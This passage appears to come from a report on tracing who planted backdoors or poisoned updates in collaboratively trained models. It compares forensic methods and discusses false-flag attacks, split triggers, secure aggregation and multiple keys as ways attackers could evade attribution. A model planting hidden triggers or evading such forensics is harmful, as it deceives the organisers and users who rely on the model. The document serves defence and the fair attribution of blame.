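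| Attack | UTrace, 1 owner | UTrace, 4 owners | Forgetting, 1 owner | Forgetting, 4 owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (trigger and false label) | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation (one kind of image mislabelled) | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| Witches' Brew (subtle changes, true labels) | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (hidden trigger, true labels) | 35% | 0.2% | 79% | 9% |

Both methods work well against the crudest attack and badly against subtle attacks by several owners. The rankings were much more reliable than the accusations. In the Witches' Brew attacks, UTrace always ranked a dishonest owner first, even when none scored high enough to be accused. Investigators could use such a ranking to decide whose updates to re-run.

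Attackers can also split the trigger. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) describes earlier attacks in which each contributor plants one part of a pattern and the merged model responds to the whole. Each part should still receive some score on the complete trigger, but a lower one than a full backdoor would.

### When the log hides individual updates

Some runs use secure aggregation to protect contributors' data. For example, contributors can add random masks to their updates that cancel out in the total, so the coordinator learns the total without seeing any single update. Rizzini and colleagues point out that the log may then contain only commitments to the hidden values. Investigators could find that round 418 made the harmful answer more likely but be unable to tell which of its 20 contributors was responsible.

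They could ask all 20 contributors to reveal the updates behind their commitments. Honest contributors who kept their files could clear themselves, but contributor 7 could claim to have lost its copy, and some honest contributors will really have lost theirs.

Changing the participants from round to round would also help. If a random 10 of the 20 took part in each round, and investigators could identify the 10 bad rounds, the chance that any honest contributor had been in all of them would be only about 1%. In the example run, everyone takes part in every round, so investigators can't use participation to narrow down the suspects.

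UTrace is a more complete solution. Several servers jointly compute on encrypted shares of the data and reveal only a score for each owner. A search takes about three and a half minutes for CIFAR-10 on a fast local network. But preparing the records takes 1,372 hours (57 days) when the system has to withstand servers that actively cheat, which makes UTrace unrealistic for a large language model.

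### How an innocent contributor could get the blame

Even a low error rate can make a false accusation likely when investigators test many people. In its main tests, FLForensics wrongly flagged up to 3 of 80 honest contributors, and it flagged 10 of 80 in some tests of weaker attacks. At the 3-in-80 rate, if errors were independent, an inquiry into the example run would have about a 52% chance of accusing at least one of the 19 honest contributors. Rose and colleagues' target of 0.1% would reduce that chance to about 2%.

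An attacker can also steer the investigation by choosing which example to report. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone crafts an input that leads the search to an innocent data provider. Suppose contributor 12 trained on a lot of Portuguese legal text. Contributor 7 could anonymously report the harmful behaviour with a prompt in legal Portuguese, and contributor 12's updates would score high simply because they improved the model's legal Portuguese.

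The second score in FLForensics suggests a defence. Investigators could score each update on the reported prompt and on the same prompt without the trigger phrase, then compare the two scores. They should also write their own prompts containing the phrase. The comparison works less well when the trigger is a topic or a style, since nobody can remove it without changing the rest of the prompt.

Attackers who know the scoring method may be able to evade it. Rose and colleagues assume that poisoned data push the model directly towards the harmful answer, but suggest that an attacker might instead change how the network represents its inputs, so that the behaviour emerges indirectly. They haven't shown that such an attack works.

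Correct scores can still lead investigators to accuse the wrong party. If the organiser assigned poisoned documents to contributor 12, that contributor's update did help to plant the behaviour. Investigators should therefore re-run every suspicious update before they accuse anyone. If the declared data reproduce the update, the evidence points to whoever supplied the documents. Tracing the documents further requires reliable records of where each one came from, which in many cases would be a web page that anyone could have edited.

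If the poisoned documents are spread evenly over the dataset, each contributor trains on about a dozen of them and none stands out. An investigator who expects to find a culprit could easily mistake the highest of 20 similar scores for evidence.

### From a key to a person

Suppose the replay and the re-runs implicate the holder of key 7. The signatures prove that somebody with that key submitted the bad updates, but the key's owner may say that a thief did it. The log can occasionally support this claim, for instance if two different updates for the same round carry valid signatures from the same key. A theft reported before anyone discovered the behaviour is also much more convincing than one reported afterwards. An organiser can reduce such disputes by letting contributors cancel a lost key and requiring them to keep keys on a separate device.

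One person can also hold many keys. If contributor 7 had joined under 10 names and submitted one bad update under each, every key would have an almost perfect record. This would most weaken methods that build up evidence over time. Subramanian and colleagues' defence, for example, keeps a history for each contributor and needs identifiers that stay the same throughout training. One of its measures starts working only after a contributor has appeared five times, so someone who changed keys every four rounds would never trigger it.

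Requiring a deposit for each key makes extra keys expensive. At $10,000 per key, 10 keys tie up $100,000, and the organiser can take the money without knowing anyone's name. But the organiser has to hold the deposit for as long as a planted behaviour might stay hidden. If a user finds the behaviour a year after training ends and the organiser has already returned the money, it has no deposit left to take. Holding $10,000 for an extra year costs an honest contributor about $500 in lost interest at 5%, and many volunteers don't have $10,000 to spare.

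Vetting links keys to people more directly. An organiser can ask for identity documents or accept only known institutions. INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, for example, accepted only approved participants. Vetting gives investigators somebody to question, but it excludes people who can't or won't identify themselves. As a compromise, an independent body could check identities, issue one key per person, and reveal a name only after a re-run has shown that an update was false. Contributors would have to trust that body, and an attacker could still pay other people to register.

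### Causing a behaviour and intending it

Even when investigators know who submitted a damaging update, they may not know whether that person meant any harm. A contributor could have a faulty chip or a contaminated file, or could unknowingly train on text from a model that passes on a hidden trait. Different findings support different conclusions:

| Finding | What it supports | Innocent explanation that remains |
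|---|---|---|
| The update made the harmful answer more likely | It contributed to the behaviour | The assigned data were poisoned |
| The behaviour disappears when a replay replaces the update | It was a cause in this run | The same, or chance if there was no control |
| The declared work doesn't reproduce the update | Somebody submitted different work under that key | Faulty hardware, wrong software or a stolen key |
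| All 10 failed updates favour the same harmful answer | The failures have a common source | The same contaminated file each time |
| The contributor's computer contains text written to plant the trigger | Somebody planned it | Another person used the computer |

The fourth finding is especially useful because it can come from the log itself. Random hardware faults should make the harmful answer less likely about as often as they make it more likely, so the chance that all 10 would make it more likely is about 1 in 1,000. That practically rules out random faults, but to distinguish a plan from a repeated mistake, investigators need evidence from outside the log, such as messages, payments, or proof that the contributor used the trigger before anyone else knew about it.

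Shan and colleagues want a person to confirm any result before anyone makes a lasting decision based on it. The amount of confirmation needed depends on the decision. Once an organiser knows the cause, it can remove a damaging update and retrain the model without accusing anybody. It might suspend a key after one failed re-run, since the owner can appeal and would miss only a few rounds. Keeping a large deposit or publishing someone's name can do lasting damage to an innocent person, so the organiser should first give the accused the evidence and a chance to repeat the tests.
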